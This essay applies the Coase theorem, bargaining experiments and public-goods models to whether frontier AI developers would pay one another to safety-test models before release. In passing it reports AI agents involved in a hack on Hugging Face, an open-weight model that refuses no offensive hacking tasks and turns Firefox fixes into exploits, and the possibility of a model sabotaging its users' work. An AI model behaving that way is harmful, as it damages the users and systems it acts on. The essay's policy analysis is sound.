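Legislators want to make developers' liability clearer and broader. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

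Unclear rights can prevent a deal even when both sides know all the costs and benefits. Suppose B believes a court would award it the full 6 after an accident. The test is then worth only 4 more to B than its legal claim, so B offers at most 4. A believes it would owe nothing and asks for at least 7. They fail to agree, although the surplus is still 3. Deryugina and colleagues found that in prominent environmental lawsuits, disagreement over whether the polluter had the right to pollute was a major reason the parties went to court instead of making a deal.

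### What could B pay with?

Economists usually express side payments in money, but people often compensate each other in kind. Deryugina and colleagues describe a noisy chemical plant that gave its neighbours chocolates, and a man who offered to buy his upstairs neighbour a rug to muffle a grandchild's basketball. AI developers have more valuable things to offer each other.

Money is the easiest form of payment to adjust, since B can raise an offer from 8.5 to 8.6. But paying a rival to hold back a product may worry competition authorities, and developers might prefer to offer something else.

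One alternative is computing power. In July 2026 Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of it, along with full records of what the agents had done during the break-in. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Constantin reported the demand in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive made the request instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The request shows that an AI company will ask for payment in computing power, but it sought compensation after the damage, and economists disagree about whether such settlements count as Coasean bargains.

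B could also ease A's doubts about its motives by lending A enough computing power to finish the test in half the time. Only 2 in sales would then move to B, instead of 4. A rival that wanted the delay would not make that offer, so the offer is some evidence that B cares about the test.

B could also pay with tests it has already written, which cost almost nothing to copy. If the tests reduced A's cost from 12 to 9, A would need only 4 more from B to go ahead, and the surplus would double to 6. But a company can't pay with a tool it has already given away, as Anthropic has done with Petri.

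Some of these ideas are older than the current talks. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, proposed rewarding good conduct with early access to the newest computing power, and working jointly on datasets for safety research. It also cited a more drastic offer in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. A developer with that assurance would have less reason to fear losing customers while it tested.

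Finally, B can compensate A by testing its own model. Suppose B's test has the same costs and benefits as A's. If both test, each loses 7 on its own test and gains 10 from the other's, so each ends up 3 better off with no payment between them. If they test at the same time, no customers move between them. Each then spends 8, saves 5 on its own model and gains 6 from its rival's greater safety, for the same net gain of 3.

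### When is a promise enough?

Trading one test for another works only if both companies keep their word, because each could let its rival test and then skip its own test. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B tests | B skips its test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | +3, +3 | −7, +10 |
| **A skips its test** | +10, −7 | 0, 0 |

A gets 7 more by skipping its test, whether or not B tests, and the same is true of B. So both skip and get nothing, although each would get 3 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

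Askell and colleagues used a table like this to ask when competing AI companies would develop their systems responsibly. They were considering races in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledged that companies which arrive later sometimes do better. In their model, a company cooperates if it expects to gain more by cooperating than by not doing so, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. If A puts the chance that B will test at p, A should test only if

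3p − 7(1 − p) > 10p.

This simplifies to −7 > 0, which is never true. Trust can't solve the problem, because a company that is certain its rival will test still gains by skipping its own test. The two need a contract with a penalty for skipping, and if the penalty were more than 7, both would test. Under Coase's assumptions they could sign and enforce such a contract at no cost, so the theorem predicts a deal.

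Things change if the companies expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each pair of releases there is a three-in-four chance of another, so that they expect four rounds on average. Each can now choose between never testing and testing for as long as the other does. If both choose to test, each expects 4 × 3 = 12. A company that never tests gets 10 from its rival's first test and nothing afterwards, because the rival stops too. The rival loses 7 in the first round. A should now test if

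12p − 7(1 − p) > 10p,

which is true when p is greater than 7/9, or about 78%. Neither company wants to cheat a partner that it expects to cooperate, though each still fears being the only one to test.

Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each be tempted to settle for a hare. Each developer needs only assurance that the other will test. Regular talks, early test results or a visit to the other's offices might be enough. Askell and colleagues observe that the prospect of reward and retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, which is easier to solve.

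The improvement depends on the companies expecting enough future rounds. If the chance of another round falls to one half, they expect only two rounds, and cooperation is worth 6 while cheating is worth 10, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead has little reason to fear how its rival will respond in the following round.

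They list five things that favour cooperation, each matching a quantity in the example: trust (p), a larger gain when both companies cooperate (the 3), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the −7), a smaller gain from letting the other down (the 10), and a worse result when neither cooperates (the 0). Shared test tools reduce the loss from testing alone. Liability makes skipping the tests less attractive whatever the rival does.

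Side payments matter most when the companies are unequal. Suppose B is smaller, so that its test costs it only 10 and benefits A by only 6, while the figures for A's test stay the same. If both test, B gains 5 but A loses 1, so A would refuse a plain exchange of tests even if it trusted B completely. If B also pays A 3, each company gains 2. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that when cooperation raises the total but leaves one side worse off, it becomes more likely if the two can bargain over how to share the gain.

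They acknowledge that their model has limits. Companies can test more or less thoroughly and can fall short of a promise without meaning to, and their rivals may not be able to tell whether they have kept it.

The developers' conduct in 2026 suggests that their incentives differ between kinds of safety work. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic whatever his competitors did, so presumably he thought the step worth taking even alone and had no dilemma to solve. Showing an unreleased model to a competitor could harm a developer far more if the competitor gave nothing back, and no developer has publicly offered to do it unconditionally.

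## What happened when experimenters had people bargain under Coase's assumptions?

Developers A and B know each other's figures and can sign a binding contract, so they should agree on the efficient amount of testing. Regan objected that they might still fail to agree because each holds out for a larger share. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, who listed the theorem's eight conditions, reproduced most of them in a laboratory and counted how often people reached the efficient agreement.

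### The controller and the chart

They put two students, called A and B, in a room with a chart of seven numbers, each of which paid a different pair of amounts. A coin toss made one student the controller, who could pick a number alone and end the matter there. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, reproduces one of the charts, to which the last column adds the totals:

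| Number | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

The controller is like a developer that is free to release its model untested. Without a bargain, A would choose number 6 and get $11, while B would choose number 0 and get $12. Number 1 has the highest combined payoff, but it pays A only $4 and B $10, so A has no reason to choose it when in control unless B hands over some of that $10.

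The instructions allowed the other student to try to persuade the controller and to offer part or all of his or her earnings. If the two signed a form stating their deal, the experimenters paid them accordingly, so neither had to trust the other to keep it.

When A controls, a deal on number 1 has a surplus of $3, because the pair receive $14 instead of $11. B must pay A at least $7 to bring A up to $11, and can pay up to $10 without losing money. When B controls, the surplus is $2, and A must pay B between $2 and $4. According to the theorem, the pair should choose number 1 whoever controls. If the controller is self-interested, they should also end up with at least what they could have had without a deal, which is $11 for A and $12 for B.

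Hoffman and Spitzer varied the size of the group and how much each student knew. Some students saw only their own column of payoffs, though they were free to tell the others what was in it. McAdams gives these counts:

| Group | Payoffs each student saw | Efficient choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one controller | Everyone's | 23 of 24 |
| Two people, one controller | Own only | 19 of 20 |
| Three people | Everyone's | 27 of 29 |
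| Three people, one controller | Own only | 19 of 21 |
| Three people, two joint controllers | Own only | 9 of 15 |

The table omits five of the study's 114 decisions. About 89.5% of all 114 were efficient. Deryugina and colleagues give that figure as the rate for the sessions with one controller and known payoffs, but the rate in those sessions was higher.

The exception is the last row, where two of the three students each named a number and the lower one set everyone's payoff, so either could undo what the other wanted by going lower. This condition is the most like a group of developers in which several could spoil an agreement and none has seen the others' accounts. Fifteen decisions are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but a fall from about 90% to 60% is large enough to take seriously.

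### Why would anyone take $7 instead of $11?

In over half of the 114 decisions, the students divided the money to within a dollar of equally. In the two-person sessions with full information, 5 of the 12 pairs who bargained once came that close to an even split, as did all 12 decisions by pairs who bargained twice. On the chart above, splitting the total for number 1 evenly gives each student $7. If A has control and accepts that split, A gives up a certain $11.

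Such a deal is still efficient, because the pair chose the number with the largest total payoff. But it contradicts the assumption that people try to maximise their own payoff, since these controllers agreed to number 1 even though they would have earned more by acting alone.

Deryugina and colleagues point out that the design could not separate a wish for fairness from a wish for efficiency. A controller who cared only about equality could choose number 2 and give each person $6, but number 1 with a side payment gives each person $7. Fair-minded and greedy pairs would therefore both choose number 1, so a high rate of efficient choices doesn't show which motive led to them. This is a serious gap when applying the results to companies, because the results might depend on courtesy, and it is hard to imagine a board letting a rival have half the proceeds for that reason.

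Harrison and McKee (1985), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Coase Theorem*, tried to address this weakness with a similar design and different incentives. They first ran some sessions in which the students could not pay each other, a comparison the 1982 study lacked. Side payments clearly made the decisions more efficient. According to McAdams, none of the 12 decisions made without them was efficient. When payments were allowed, 15 of 17 decisions under a single controller were efficient, as were 33 of 34 when both students had to agree or face either a random payoff or nothing.

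The experimenters then raised the stakes slightly. When the surplus was $1, 9 of 15 pairs divided the money generously. When it was $2, only 1 of 9 did. Practice had a similar effect. Students who became sole controllers after first bargaining under the rule that both must agree took at least their guaranteed amount in 13 of 17 bargains, presumably because they had learned the value of being able to decide alone.

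Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, tried another explanation, which was that a coin toss gives nobody a moral claim to the larger share. In half of their sessions the students played a simple game for the controller's role instead. In half of each kind, the experimenters also told the winner that he or she had "earned" the right. The replication by Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, reprints the results:

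| How they chose the controller | Wording | Efficient choices | Exactly equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Neutral | 20 of 22 | 10 |
| Coin toss | "Earned" | 19 of 20 | 9 |
| Game | Neutral | 18 of 22 | 9 |
| Game | "Earned" | 21 of 22 | 4 |

Controllers who had won the game and were told they had earned the role kept, on average, $4.52 more than an equal split. Those chosen by coin toss and given neutral wording kept $1.00 more. Yet pairs were about equally likely to choose the efficient number whether or not they shared the money.

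A company that has spent years and billions of dollars on a model will surely think it has earned the right to release it. Judging by these experiments, it would ask a high price for testing first, and its rivals would usually pay. Bargaining would therefore tend to produce an efficient outcome, at least when both sides know how much each of them would gain or lose from each option.

### Twenty people, and a bitter drink

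The first of the eight conditions limits a bargain to two parties, to rule out free-riding. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, ran their design with groups of three, four, ten and twenty. McAdams reports that 93% of all 445 decisions were efficient, as were 98% of the decisions by groups of ten and twenty. The share of efficient decisions was slightly lower when participants saw only their own payoffs (91%) than when they had full information (94%).

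These results are strong evidence against the view that having many parties is enough to make bargaining fail. But they don't cover every way that having more parties can make bargaining harder. The experimenters had already gathered everyone in one place, which McAdams thinks may be the hardest step for a large group, and people can bargain hard by pretending not to want a meeting. Other experimenters have found that groups larger than two have trouble bargaining when nobody's rights are defined at the outset.

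In a 1987 experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer also worked with Don Coursey to test bargaining over a discomfort that one person feels and the other can only guess at. One option paid A $10 and B nothing. The other paid A $10 and B $20, but A had to hold an ounce of a very bitter liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds. In a separate auction, people had been willing to pay an average of $4 to avoid the taste, so the second option was the efficient one. B chose it in all 22 cases where B was in control, and the pair chose it in 16 of the 18 where A was. It made no difference which of them had sampled the liquid beforehand.

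Developers would have to agree on much more than a choice between two options. In 1988, Stewart Schwab tested a more similar kind of bargaining by having students of labour law and industrial relations negotiate a contract between a company and a union. The contract had to settle wages, holidays, noise in the workplace and whether the company could move work to a non-union plant. Each student had a private sheet listing how many points each outcome was worth, and could talk about it but not show it.

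The bargainers signed 108 contracts, but only 20% captured all the available gains. Every contract had the efficient noise clause, and all but three set a wage that suited both sides. But only 33 gave enough holiday to capture all the gains from it, and 70 had the efficient clause on relocating work. Schwab also varied what the company could do if the contract didn't mention relocation. This made no significant difference to efficiency, but the side the rule favoured got a better contract overall.

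McAdams doesn't think we can tell why Schwab's students did so much worse than Hoffman and Spitzer's. Schwab's students had more to settle, were working for a grade instead of cash, and knew that their rights came from the law. The first difference seems the most relevant to testing. Two developers might easily agree to share a set of tests but settle on too little access to each other's models, or on a delay too short to be useful, and so miss out on much of the surplus.

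### Bargaining over something nobody owns

In all these experiments, the students knew who could decide, but developers often don't, because the law on who must pay after an accident is unsettled. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) examines whether people need secure ownership to reach an efficient bargain, or only an enforceable contract.

They used a token that the experimenters would buy for cash from one participant, whom we can call the user, and that was worth nothing to the other. There were three versions:

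- In the ordinary version, the other participant owned the token and could sell it to the user.
- In the second, the user already had the token, but the other could simply take it. The user could pay for a promise not to.
- In the third, the token became worthless unless the two signed a contract about who would have it.

In each version, the participant who had no use for the token named a price, and the user could only accept or refuse. Contracts bound both sides. They made a deal in about 75% of cases in every version, and the prices did not differ significantly either. Describing the taking as stealing had no visible effect. Slightly fewer pairs made a deal when the user had earned the token by doing a task. When the experimenters combined both changes, the takers named lower prices, though still more than half of the token's value.

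The result suggests that a developer with no legal right to insist that a rival run tests could still bargain for them. It could pay the rival for a promise to test, and that promise may substitute for the missing right. But a court has to enforce the promise, and Bar-Gill and Engel did not study bargaining without enforcement.

A failure rate of one in four is also high, considering that both sides knew what the token was worth and that dealing cost nothing. Bar-Gill and Engel's explanation is that people differ in how unfair a price they will put up with, and the person naming the price can't see this. If R is the most that the user will pay, the other does best by choosing the price m that maximises

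m × (the probability that R is at least m).

Suppose the token is worth $10. Four users in five will pay up to $9, and the fifth is so annoyed by steep prices that he refuses anything over $6. Asking $9 earns the seller an average of $7.20 (0.8 × $9), compared with a guaranteed $6 from asking $6. A seller who wants to earn the most on average should therefore ask $9, even though a fifth of the deals will fall through. Those deals fail without anyone making a mistake or lying about the token. Allowing only a single offer probably made this worse, since people who can talk have a chance to find out how annoyed the other is.

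Tokens also avoid a problem with real possessions. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a room and let them trade with the rest. Since the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because the owners typically wanted about twice as much as the others would pay. This endowment effect meant that who ended up with a mug depended heavily on who had it first. The effect disappeared when the three researchers used tokens with a fixed cash value, which is one reason Bar-Gill and Engel chose tokens.

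Hoffman and Spitzer's students bargained mostly over money, so their results are weak evidence about endowment effects, the tendency of people to value something more because they own it. Companies that buy and sell for a living should value most things only for the money they can bring in. A developer's managers may not see their control over a release that way, particularly if the buyer is a competitor.

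### The same bargain by chat

Backstrom and colleagues returned to the original two-person design in 2016 and 2017, with 192 students at Texas A&M University. Half bargained face to face and half by typing in a chat window. Each student made ten decisions and could always see both sets of payoffs. Some won the controller's role in a competition and were told they had earned it, while others got it by chance. Some bargained with each partner once and some twice. Each cell below is out of 120 decisions, and a split counts as even if it is within a dollar of equal.

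| How the controller got the role | Times each pair bargained | Efficient, face to face | Efficient, by chat | Even split, face to face | Even split, by chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned | Once | 112 | 78 | 54 | 5 |
| Earned | Twice | 109 | 84 | 70 | 12 |
| Chance | Once | 106 | 70 | 103 | 36 |
| Chance | Twice | 106 | 91 | 97 | 88 |

Overall, 90% of decisions were efficient when people bargained face to face, compared with 67% when they bargained by chat. The payoffs were of the same kind, the contracts were equally binding, and chat messages were free, so none of Coase's stated assumptions explains the difference.

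By chat, controllers turned down more offers and chose for themselves, and the average amount they kept beyond an equal split rose from $0.73 to $2.96. Backstrom and colleagues infer that much of the apparent generosity in the earlier experiments was a wish to avoid an awkward conversation, since controllers who cared about the other person's earnings would have shared by chat as well. Pairs who met twice and whose controller was chosen by chance, shown in the bottom row of the table, are a partial exception. They went on sharing, and their efficiency by chat caught up with the face-to-face rate by the fifth round. They may have been generous in one round because they hoped for the same in the next.

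The students without control also changed their offers. In the first round by chat, they asked controllers to give up an average of 62% of what the controllers could get alone. By the tenth round they asked for 24%, and more of their offers succeeded. Efficiency levelled off at about 80% by chat and came close to 100% face to face.

Experience also mattered when people bargained face to face. In the first two rounds with an earned role and repeated partners, only 15 of 24 face-to-face decisions were efficient, well below the 21 of 22 that Hoffman and Spitzer had found under similar conditions. In the remaining eight rounds, 94 of 96 decisions were efficient.

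Harrison and McKee's controllers became greedier without losing the deal, but when people bargained by chat, greed came with many lost deals. The most likely explanation is that greed does little harm when the other side expects it. The students bargaining by chat began by asking for an equal split, which the controller had no reason to grant, and did better once they offered the controller more than the fallback. Professional negotiators would not need ten rounds to learn that, but they would need to know the other side's fallback, and developers don't have a chart showing it as the students did.

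### How much of this applies to companies?

McAdams argues that the early experiments were limited because the experimenters enticed people with money or grades to meet in a room, and then invited them to bargain. In ordinary life, the neighbour of a noisy dog kennel may never think of offering the owner money, so McAdams objects to Hoffman and Spitzer's conclusion that the law should presume that such neighbours will bargain. His objection has less force for frontier AI developers, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been meeting about a standards body and employ people to think of deals.

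McAdams also notes that in the main experiments, the experimenters never told subjects that the other person was harming them. The controller was simply the person who could pick a number. If one student had played a kennel owner and the other a neighbor bothered by the smell, some neighbors might have refused on principle to pay. A developer that believes its rival is about to release something dangerous may likewise refuse to pay the rival to act safely, even when the payment would be smaller than the expected loss.

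The students risked only a few dollars, while companies would be bargaining over sums that could decide which of them leads the market. Harrison and McKee's results suggest that companies would be less generous than the students. They could still reach an efficient deal, but they can't rely on a sense of fairness to settle the price. The chat results give another reason not to rely on it, since a company's negotiator can blame a refusal on the board and needn't feel embarrassed.

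The printed payoffs are a bigger problem. In a series of experiments on lawsuits, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues had people work out the stakes from evidence instead. They gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case, assigned one student to each side, and let them negotiate for half an hour. If the two failed to settle, a judge's valuation decided the award and both paid legal costs. Each student knew that the other had read the same pages, yet the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher, on average, than the defendants did. The judge's actual figure was $30,560.

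In a follow-up, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the testimony. Of these pairs, 94% settled, compared with 72% of pairs who knew their side before reading. People apparently interpret evidence in their own favour when they have a stake in it, and then find the other side's offers unreasonable.

Two developers estimating how likely an untested model is to cause an accident would be in the same position as the plaintiff and defendant, but with worse evidence. The company that built the model would tend to think it safe, while its rival would tend to think it dangerous, and both might be sincere. Sharing more information may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can interpret the new information in its own favour. Experimenters have also found that bargaining breaks down more often and produces more inefficient deals when people don't know how much the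 disputed thing is worth to the other side.

AI developers probably benefit from having more time to bargain than experimental subjects. Deryugina and colleagues report that Tim Prante and colleagues pooled the results of Coasean experiments in 2007 and found that time limits and transaction costs made efficient deals less likely, while full information and meeting face to face made them more likely. Developers can take months and meet in person, but they have more clauses to settle than Schwab's students did, and a model may be released before they finish.

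The experimenter carried out the students' contracts, so a student who signed a form got exactly what was on it. The students were also only choosing a number, which can't be done badly. AI developers will have no experimenter to carry out their agreement, and a developer can run an agreed test carelessly without its rival necessarily finding out. The students' bargains also couldn't harm anyone outside the laboratory, and no outsider could undercut them. When developers agree on testing, customers may pay more, other companies may release first, and the public bears some of the risk if the developers agree to do too little.

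The experiments give good reason to think that a few well-informed parties who can meet, talk and bind themselves will usually find the deal that is worth most to them. They give much less reason to expect this from parties who disagree about the facts. In the laboratory counterpart of several developers with vetoes and private accounts, the parties reached that deal only nine times out of fifteen.

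### Bargains outside the laboratory

Deryugina and colleagues looked for bargains of this kind over real environmental damage. They found a modest number, but can't say how common such bargains are because the parties don't have to report them. They also can't tell whether any bargain was efficient, because the parties' consent shows that each expected to gain, but nobody can observe the best deal they might have made.

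Many of the bargains took place under the threat of a lawsuit. In 2002 the power company American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents complained about ash from its plant, and paid well above the market price. Nobody sued, but the town's lawyers had threatened to. Chemical and oil companies have bought out their neighbours in similar circumstances. AI developers would face this pressure only if their rivals had credible legal claims against them, and at present rivals mostly don't.

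Sometimes the victim of pollution pays the polluter to reduce it. The French water company Vittel found that fertiliser from nearby farms was getting into its spring, at levels that were legal but could have made the water lose its status as "mineral". Vittel bought some farms and signed long contracts with 26 farmers, who cut their use of fertiliser in return for an upfront payment, a yearly fee, subsidised labour and advice, and grazing on Vittel's land. The costs of bargaining were small compared with the value of the brand. The farmers tried to negotiate as a group, but some preferred to deal alone, and each contract Vittel signed weakened the position of those still holding out. A single large AI developer with a lot to lose from an accident might similarly pay smaller ones to do safety testing.

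On the Rhine, several polluters and a victim shared the cost of reducing pollution. A potash mine owned by the French state was dumping chloride salts into the river, which damaged farming and drinking water downstream. The mine produced 30 to 40% of the salt load, and German and Swiss companies also dumped salts. In 1972 the governments of France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to compensate the mine for the profits it would lose by dumping less. France paid 30% of the cost and the Netherlands, which was downstream, paid 34%. The other two countries would rather help pay for the mine's reductions than make their own companies dump less.

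The talks went so badly that at one point the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from France, but the agreement lasted. In 1991 the parties cut Switzerland's share from 6% to 3% because its main source of chlorides had closed, and moved a quarter of the money to purifying water in the Netherlands, which had become the cheaper remedy. So four parties with unequal stakes managed to divide a cost twice, though they were governments and could raise the money from taxpayers.

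Finland had less success with sulphur from smelters in north-western Russia. It was willing to pay for a clean-up and spent a decade trying to arrange one, with support from Norway and Sweden, but failed. Deryugina and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the disorder in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly to the difficulty of writing and enforcing contracts there.

In most of the larger bargains that succeeded, a government, an environmental group or a similar body acted for many people at once. In Santa Maria, California, residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot could each have waited for the others to buy out its owner. The city council taxed them and used the money to pay him to close. A standards body could similarly use its members' fees to fund testing, but unlike the council, it couldn't tax those who stayed out.

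Competing companies have also tried to do without such a body. Oil companies that draw on the same underground field can waste much of the oil by racing to pump it, so all could gain from an agreement to pump more slowly. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found in 1984 that four or five companies could negotiate such an agreement. Ten to twelve could agree only on asking the state to step in, and more than twelve reached no agreement. In a companion study, they found that companies' unequal information about the fields also made agreement harder. Hoffman and Spitzer's groups of twenty almost always reached the efficient outcome, but their members could talk in one room about amounts printed on a sheet, whereas the oil companies had to argue about how much oil lay under each other's land.

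## Are there few enough parties, and are the right ones at the table?

In the oil fields, groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, but groups of more than twelve could not. The number of AI developers could fall in either range, depending on who counts as a developer. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, there are four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA. A group that small, or slightly larger, could probably negotiate an agreement.

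Many more developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews the new models of early 2026. They included several from China, such as MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, as well as Tiny Aya from Cohere in Canada. The first on the list, a 400-billion-parameter model, came from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not been following. Adding the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, along with Meta, Microsoft and xAI, brings the total to more than a dozen. The group can also change quickly, so an agreement that covered every serious developer in January might be missing one by March.

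Most of these companies trail the leaders. If they trailed by years, the leaders could ignore them.

### A lead of a few months

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. That figure is for general ability. For hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

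These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

A short gap between the leaders and the developers behind them makes an agreement more expensive for the leaders. In the two-developer example, A's test cost 12, saved A 5 and benefited B by 10, but 4 of B's 10 came from sales that A lost during the delay. If those sales go to C, a developer outside the agreement, B's benefit falls to 6. The test is then worth only 11 to A and B together, less than its cost, so they drop it. Counting C's sales, the test is still worth 3 more than it costs, but C gets its 4 without paying anything, and A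 and B have no reason to care about C's profits.

How many customers leave depends on the length of the delay. A leader that waits a month still has the newest abilities to sell when it releases its model. If it waits as long as its lead over open-weight rivals, one of them will have caught up with the delayed model by the time it is released.

The gap also limits what the leaders' testing can prevent. If a test shows that A's model sabotages its users' work, A can fix the model, and the fix is useful whatever other developers release. If a test shows that the model can help criminals break into computers, A can make it refuse, but that protects people only until criminals can download an equally capable model that doesn't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused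 none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. A developer can't enforce safeguards on copies of a model once its weights are published. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report that a later version, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes.

An agreement among the leaders would still help. Their models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so testing them gives software makers and governments a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with the same ability. This is less valuable than preventing the misuse altogether, so the leaders would presumably pay less for it.

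They could try to bring the Chinese developers in. Amodei's plan of September 2026 ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. ABC News reported that he thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and limiting the speed of AI progress would be harder still. So even Amodei, who favours the agreement that would close the gap in shared testing, thinks it would be difficult to reach, and it would be a deal between governments.

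### Why pay if the others will?

Suppose the outsiders don't matter, and only five developers need to agree. Each could still stay away and let the rest pay for the testing. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had overlooked part of what "voluntary" means, which is that a party can refuse to bargain at all. In their model, each party first decides on its own whether to join, and then those who joined bargain as Coase described.

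Suppose that a testing programme costs $15 million a year and would benefit each of the five developers by $6 million, whether or not that developer helps to pay. (These figures are again invented.) The developers that join share the cost equally, and they run the programme if their combined benefit is at least the cost.

| Developers that join | Does the programme run? | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's net gain |
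|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.25 | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | – |

If all five join, each pays 3 and has 3 left. But a developer that leaves gets 6, because the other four still find the programme worth paying for. A second developer can leave for the same reason. When only three remain, each has 1 left after paying 5, but none will leave, because two members would gain only 12 from the programme and wouldn't run it. Neither outsider will join, since that would reduce its gain from 6 to 2.25. A group of exactly three is therefore stable.

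The programme needs only three of the five developers, and the total gain is as large with three members as with five. The difficulty is deciding which three will pay. Every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, but if three refuse to join, the programme won't run and nobody will gain anything.

Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, studied the same problem among countries that would all benefit from less pollution. They argue that identical parties have no obvious way to decide which of them will pay and which will stay out, so it is reasonable to assume that each joins with some probability, p. They also cite Richard Benedick, an American negotiator of environmental treaties, who complained that academics treat negotiation as a mechanical process whose result is certain.

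In equilibrium, p has to make joining and staying out equally attractive, or every developer would choose whichever was better. Joining pays only if exactly two of the other four join, because the third member then makes the programme possible and gains 1. If three others join, the programme runs anyway and the fourth member has spent 3.75 for nothing. If all four others join, the fifth has spent 3 for nothing. Writing P(k) for the chance that exactly k of the other four join, this gives

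1 × P(2) = 3.75 × P(3) + 3 × P(4).

The three chances are 6p²(1 − p)², 4p³(1 − p) and p⁴, which reduces the equation to 6p² − 9p + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.27. At least three of the five then join only about 13% of the time, and each developer gains 0.38 on average, compared with 3 if they all joined.

Cutting the programme's cost can make it much more likely to run, but too small a cut could make it less likely. If pooled tools cut the cost from 15 to 7, two members would be enough, each would gain 2.5, and the programme would run about 58% of the time. At a cost of 11.5, two members could just afford the programme, but each would gain only 0.25, so hardly anyone would join and it would run less than 2% of the time. In Hong and Karp's model, too, participation is very low when the smallest workable group barely breaks even, but high when the cost is low enough.

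The 13% figure is too pessimistic as a forecast for AI, because developers are not identical and they talk to each other before deciding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already identified themselves as likely payers by starting the talks on SAFA. But the model suggests why other developers might be happy to let them pay.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment on Dixit and Olson's game in which groups also did better than the theory predicted, especially when they were larger, though they fell short of full efficiency. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate. The groups' better-than-predicted performance fits Hoffman and Spitzer's finding that a large number of parties doesn't by itself prevent a bargain, though Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects could not opt out.

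### Can later talks repair the damage?

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) sets out two objections that defenders of the Coase theorem make to Dixit and Olson's argument. One is that the theorem requires clear property rights, which nobody has over a benefit that no one can be excluded from. The other is that the game has efficient outcomes, and it is unclear why rational parties couldn't coordinate on one of them.

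Ellingsen and Paltseva answered both with an example about two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families do best by buying the good cable together, which leaves each with 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other can buy a cable alone and then sell it access at a price that splits the value of that access equally. The buyer gains 4 from the good cable (24 − 32 + 12) and 5 from the poor one (20 − 25 + 10), so it buys the poor one, and the family that waited gets 10 instead of 8.

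A testing centre could be like the cable if its owners can keep others out. A developer could wait for its rivals to build the centre and then buy access from them. The builders would then choose a cheaper centre, because they would recover only part of what a better one would be worth to the latecomer.

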